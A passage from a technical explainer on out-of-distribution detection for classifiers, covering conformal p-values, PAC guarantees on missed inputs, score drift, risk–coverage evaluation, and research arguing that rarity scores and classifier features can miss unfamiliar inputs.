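The argument covers only familiar inputs, so it doesn't limit how many OOD inputs the detector misses. It would hold even for a detector that scored every input at random, which would flag the intended 5% of familiar inputs and miss 95% of OOD inputs.

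The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. For one particular set, the true rate of false alarms can be higher or lower. Bates and colleagues use an existing result that gives its exact distribution, from which these ranges follow:

| Calibration inputs | Range that contains the true false-alarm rate 95% of the time |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 1.6% to 9.9% |
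| 1,000 | 3.7% to 6.4% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% to 5.4% |

Stricter thresholds need more data, because fewer calibration inputs lie beyond them. Bates and colleagues note that with a target of 1%, the true rate could well exceed 1.5% even with 1,600 calibration inputs.

Developers who want a guarantee for their own calibration set can also use adjusted p-values. The developer chooses a confidence level, such as 90%, and the adjustment raises each p-value to allow for an unlucky calibration set. With 1,000 calibration inputs, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038. The filter then raises fewer alarms, so it catches fewer OOD inputs.

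Conformal p-values can also limit the share of alarms that are false, which was the problem in the base-rate example. The operator collects a batch of inputs and applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For a batch of 10,000 and a limit of 10%, the procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most 0.10 × k/10,000, and flags the first k inputs. Bates and colleagues prove that the limit holds on average over calibration sets, even though every p-value in the batch depends on the same calibration set.

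The procedure may meet the limit by flagging nothing. With 1,000 calibration inputs, no p-value can be smaller than 1/1,001, so the procedure flags either no inputs or at least 100. If only 44 inputs stand out, it will probably flag none. An isolation forest makes very small p-values harder to reach, because inputs beyond the training range score no higher than inputs at its edge.

### A guarantee about misses

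To limit misses, a developer needs some information about OOD inputs. In *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018) get it from a second, unlabelled sample that mixes familiar and OOD inputs. (This Liu is not the one who co-invented the isolation forest.) PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which here means that, with high probability, the catch rate is close to the target or above it.

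In a survey of freshwater insects, for example, scientists have labelled pictures of the species they study, and each new sample also contains other species. The scientists don't know which insects belong to those other species, but they may know roughly what share of the sample they make up.

Let a be the OOD share of the mixed sample. For any threshold, let F_clean and F_mixed be the shares of the clean and mixed samples that score below it. The mixed sample is part familiar and part OOD, so subtracting the familiar part leaves an estimate of the share of OOD inputs that the threshold misses:

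share missed = (F_mixed − (1 − a) × F_clean) / a

Suppose 10% of the mixed sample is OOD, and 95% of the clean sample and 90% of the mixed sample fall below a threshold. The filter then misses an estimated (0.90 − 0.9 × 0.95)/0.1, or 45%, of OOD inputs. If a lower threshold has 70% of the clean sample and 63.5% of the mixed sample below it, the estimate drops to 5%, but the filter flags 30% of familiar inputs. The algorithm chooses the highest threshold that keeps the estimated misses within the target.

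Dividing by a small a magnifies any error in the two measured shares, so the guarantee needs a lot of data when OOD inputs are rare. If both samples have n inputs, ε is the extra share of misses the developer will tolerate, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, the theorem requires:

n > ½ · ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) · (1/ε)² · ((2 − a)/a)²

For 95% confidence of catching at least 90% of OOD inputs, with the algorithm aiming for 95%, this gives:

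| OOD share of the mixed sample | Inputs needed in each sample |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 7,900 |
| 20% | 71,000 |
| 10% | 315,000 |
| 1% | 35 million |

Samples far smaller than the theorem requires often work. Liu and colleagues tested the algorithm with isolation forests of 1,000 trees. They scored each clean point using only the trees not built on it, which avoids the problem with training scores described above. On artificial data with nine features, they shifted OOD inputs by three standard deviations in three or four features. With a 10% OOD share and 1,000 inputs per sample, the filter caught 93% of OOD inputs on average and flagged 1.7% of familiar ones. With a 1% share and 100 inputs per sample, it caught only 71% of OOD inputs.

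They also divided the classes of several real datasets into familiar and OOD. The table gives the forest's results when it aimed to catch 95% and a tenth of the mixed sample was OOD:

| Dataset | Inputs in each sample | OOD inputs caught | Familiar inputs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forest cover | 13,624 | 95% | 0.2% |
| Space shuttle readings | 5,000 | 94% | 10% |
| Satellite images | 1,532 | 92% | 13% |
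| Scanned digits | 568 | 88% | 15% |
| Letters | 788 | 88% | 21% |
| Blocks of a page layout | 4,912 | 95% | 24% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 11,154 | 97% | 40% |

The catch rates are near the target on the larger datasets, but the false alarm rates vary widely. The guarantee holds for any reasonable detector, but a weak one raises more false alarms to meet it. When maximum softmax probability replaced the forest on small photographs, the filter caught 90% of unfamiliar images but also flagged 62% of familiar ones.

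The developer must also know the share a, or at least an upper limit for it. Using an upper limit preserves the guarantee but raises the number of false alarms, sometimes sharply. On the shuttle data, where a was actually 40%, using 40.8% raised the proportion of familiar inputs flagged from 6% to 22%.

The guarantee also assumes that future OOD inputs come from the same source as those in the mixed sample, although their share may change. A survey that samples the same rivers each year may roughly satisfy this assumption, but a new disease or a new type of camera would violate it. Liu and colleagues add that the guarantee makes no sense against an adversary. More generally, results on ordinary shift do not carry over to inputs chosen by someone who knows the filter.

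### When the familiar inputs change

A threshold stays calibrated only while the scores of familiar inputs keep the same distribution. If those scores follow a bell curve and a new camera raises them all by half a standard deviation, a threshold that used to flag 5% of familiar inputs will flag 12.6%. In the base-rate example, false alarms would rise from 495 to about 1,250 without any new kind of lesion appearing.

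Statisticians have extended conformal p-values to some kinds of drift. *ConfHit* (2026), a paper on generative design, cites versions for covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relation between inputs and labels does not. These versions give more weight to calibration inputs of the kinds that have become more common. To set the weights, the developer has to estimate how the mix of inputs has changed, which is difficult when each input has hundreds of features.

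Tracking the number of alarms is a simpler precaution. If the base-rate example described one day's inputs, the daily count would typically vary by about 23 around 539, so 700 alarms would be a clear sign of change. The operator should compare each day's count with those from the first few weeks of use rather than with the nominal 5%, since the true alarm rate for one calibration set can differ from 5%.

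Combining the p-values of a whole batch into one test can cause too many false alarms. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine them, assumes that the p-values are independent, but conformal p-values are not, because they share a calibration set. Bates and colleagues calculate that if the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, a test meant to give a false alarm 5% of the time will do so about 20% of the time, and more than 70% of the time for the worst tenth of calibration sets. They also provide a correction.

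When drift occurs, the operator can recalibrate on recent inputs. This restores the 5% rate but removes a warning. If the new camera has made the classifier less accurate, the recalibrated filter will still treat the camera's images as normal. Someone needs to check the classifier's accuracy on the new images before recalibrating.

### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

So far, an alarm has counted as right if the input was OOD. An operator who wants to avoid wrong answers needs a different measure, because classifiers also make mistakes on familiar inputs.

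Suppose the classifier in the base-rate example is right about 90% of familiar inputs. It is wrong about all 100 OOD inputs, because they belong to none of its classes. Suppose also that the forest's score has nothing to do with which familiar inputs the classifier gets wrong. The 10,000 inputs then divide as follows:

| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | 445 | 94 |
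| No alarm | 8,465 | 996 |

The classifier classifies 83% of the flagged inputs correctly. The filter catches 9% of the wrong answers, and the error rate among accepted inputs is 10.5%, barely below the 10.9% without a filter.

A classifier probably makes more mistakes on unusual inputs of a familiar kind than on ordinary ones, as the skin classifiers did on moles without pigment. If it were wrong about 30% of the familiar inputs that the filter flags, its answer would be wrong in 36% of alarms. An operator can measure the actual percentage by recording how often reviewers disagree with the classifier on flagged inputs. Reviewing a random sample of accepted inputs as well would show how many errors the filter misses.

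*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) criticizes most research on OOD detection for testing whether a detector catches outliers, when the detector is usually justified as a way to catch a classifier's mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier distinguishes apes from bears. A picture of an unfamiliar breed of ape is an outlier, but "ape" is still the right answer. Under the usual test, a detector scores better if it rejects that picture, and also if it accepts a familiar picture that the classifier gets wrong.

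They propose instead measuring the error rate among accepted inputs, averaged over all possible thresholds. They call this the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), and a lower value is better. It reflects both the filter and the classifier, so a method that improves detection by making the classifier worse gains no unfair advantage.

Jaeger and colleagues compared several confidence scores on six image collections, including tissue slides and pictures from wildlife cameras. No isolation forest took part. The closest relative was Mahalanobis distance, which also measures how unusual an input's features are. The table gives the AURC of two scores for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100:

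| Test images | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Unfamiliar kinds within a known class | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Known classes, corrupted images | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes: CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes: TinyImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| New classes: house numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

Mahalanobis distance did better in two of the three tests with new classes and worse in all the others. Across the study, no method from the literature beat the softmax baselines over a realistic range of failures. An isolation forest would probably show a similar pattern, because its score also measures how unusual an input is, not how close the classifier came to choosing another label.

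Their study also found that the usual 32-bit numbers round very confident predictions to exactly 1, so those predictions can no longer be ranked. On CIFAR-10, rounding errors affected 82% of the transformer's predictions. Switching to 64-bit numbers raised the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.95 for separating right answers from wrong ones. A forest fitted to the rounded probabilities loses the same information.

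### A rare input can still be familiar

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that built the skin-lesion filter, make a more basic objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A low softmax probability shows that the classifier is unsure which known label to choose, and a distant feature vector shows that the features are unusual, but neither establishes that the input came from a different source.

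Many ImageNet pictures contain several objects, so more than one label could be right. The classifiers in the study had low confidence on these pictures, even though they came from the same source as the training data. Scores based on the classifier's output separated them from out-of-distribution (OOD) pictures with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Such scores also let through an average of more than 60% of OOD pictures across 14 networks, with the threshold set to accept 95% of in-distribution pictures.

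Some of these misses may be harmless. In one test, a language model was trained on one dataset to judge whether a sentence implies, contradicts or is neutral towards another sentence. At 95% acceptance, the scores flagged fewer than 5% of the examples from a second dataset, SNLI. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so the model may have labelled many of its examples correctly. By Jaeger and colleagues' standard, it is right to accept the examples that the model labelled correctly.

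Fitting the forest to raw measurements does not remove the objection. Li and colleagues extend it to models of the training data that involve no classifier at all. Such a model can estimate how rare an input is among familiar ones. But the chance that an input is OOD also depends on how often OOD sources produce inputs like it:

p(x | OOD) / p(x | familiar)

They illustrate this with familiar values normally distributed around 0 and OOD values normally distributed around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Among familiar values, an input of −3 is about 12 times rarer than an input of 2. But the ratio of OOD density to familiar density is about 7 at 2 and only 0.0003 at −3, so 2 is far more suspicious. An isolation forest fitted on the familiar values would give −3 the higher score, and it cannot correct this without OOD data.

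Their conclusion that there is no simple fix applies most strongly when a developer knows nothing about future OOD inputs. Isolation forests still caught unfamiliar inputs in several of the earlier tests, because inputs from other sources are often unlike most familiar ones. The objection explains why a good result in one test may not carry over to another kind of OOD input.

### What the classifier's features leave out

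A classifier's hidden features may not record what makes an input strange, because training does little to make them record anything that doesn't help separate the classifier's own classes. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish cats from dogs, and its features for the two overlapped heavily. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537. An isolation forest would have used the same overlapping features.

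To estimate how much information the hidden features lack for telling familiar pictures from out-of-distribution (OOD) ones, researchers trained a linear classifier on the features of both. A real filter has no OOD examples to train on, so they treat the result as the best that any detector using those features could achieve. Even with features from a very large network pre-trained on internet images, the classifier's error (1 minus the AUROC) was more than 5% on a difficult set of new classes. This isn't a strict limit, because a curved boundary might separate some pictures that a linear one can't, but a forest that learns only from familiar pictures is unlikely to do better.

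Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis (2022) may explain how such detectors work. According to *Measuring Human Perception to Improve Open Set Recognition* (2022), the hypothesis is that deep networks detect novelty by the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. A picture of an unknown animal stands out because it lacks the ears or fur patterns the network has learned to recognise.

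If the hypothesis is right, the filter should make two kinds of mistake. It may flag a familiar object that is partly hidden, such as a mole covered by hair, because some of the usual features are missing. It may also miss an unfamiliar growth pictured beside a familiar mole, because all the expected features are present.

Isolation forests may be especially poor at detecting missing features, because an image with low values on every feature can look ordinary at each split. The same reason may explain the CIFAR-100 result.

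*Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) accepts the hypothesis but treats the problem as reducible with better features. It argues that detectors relying only on familiar features will consistently miss anomalies caused by new ones. Its method looks for parts of an input that the known features do not explain and adds them to the anomaly score, which reduced misses. The reconstruction error after PCA follows a similar idea, but it measures only what PCA drops from the features, so it cannot detect anything the network did not encode in them.

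Another response is to fit the forest to a network trained on a much wider range of classes. Li and colleagues agree that such pre-training generally helps, because telling more classes apart requires the network to record more differences. They also tried adding the Mahalanobis and softmax scores together, in case each detected inputs that the other missed. This helped some networks detect unfamiliar textures but gave no clear advantage on nature photographs or the difficult set of new classes. When an unfamiliar picture has the same hidden features as a familiar one, it also has the same output probabilities, so combining the two scores cannot separate them.
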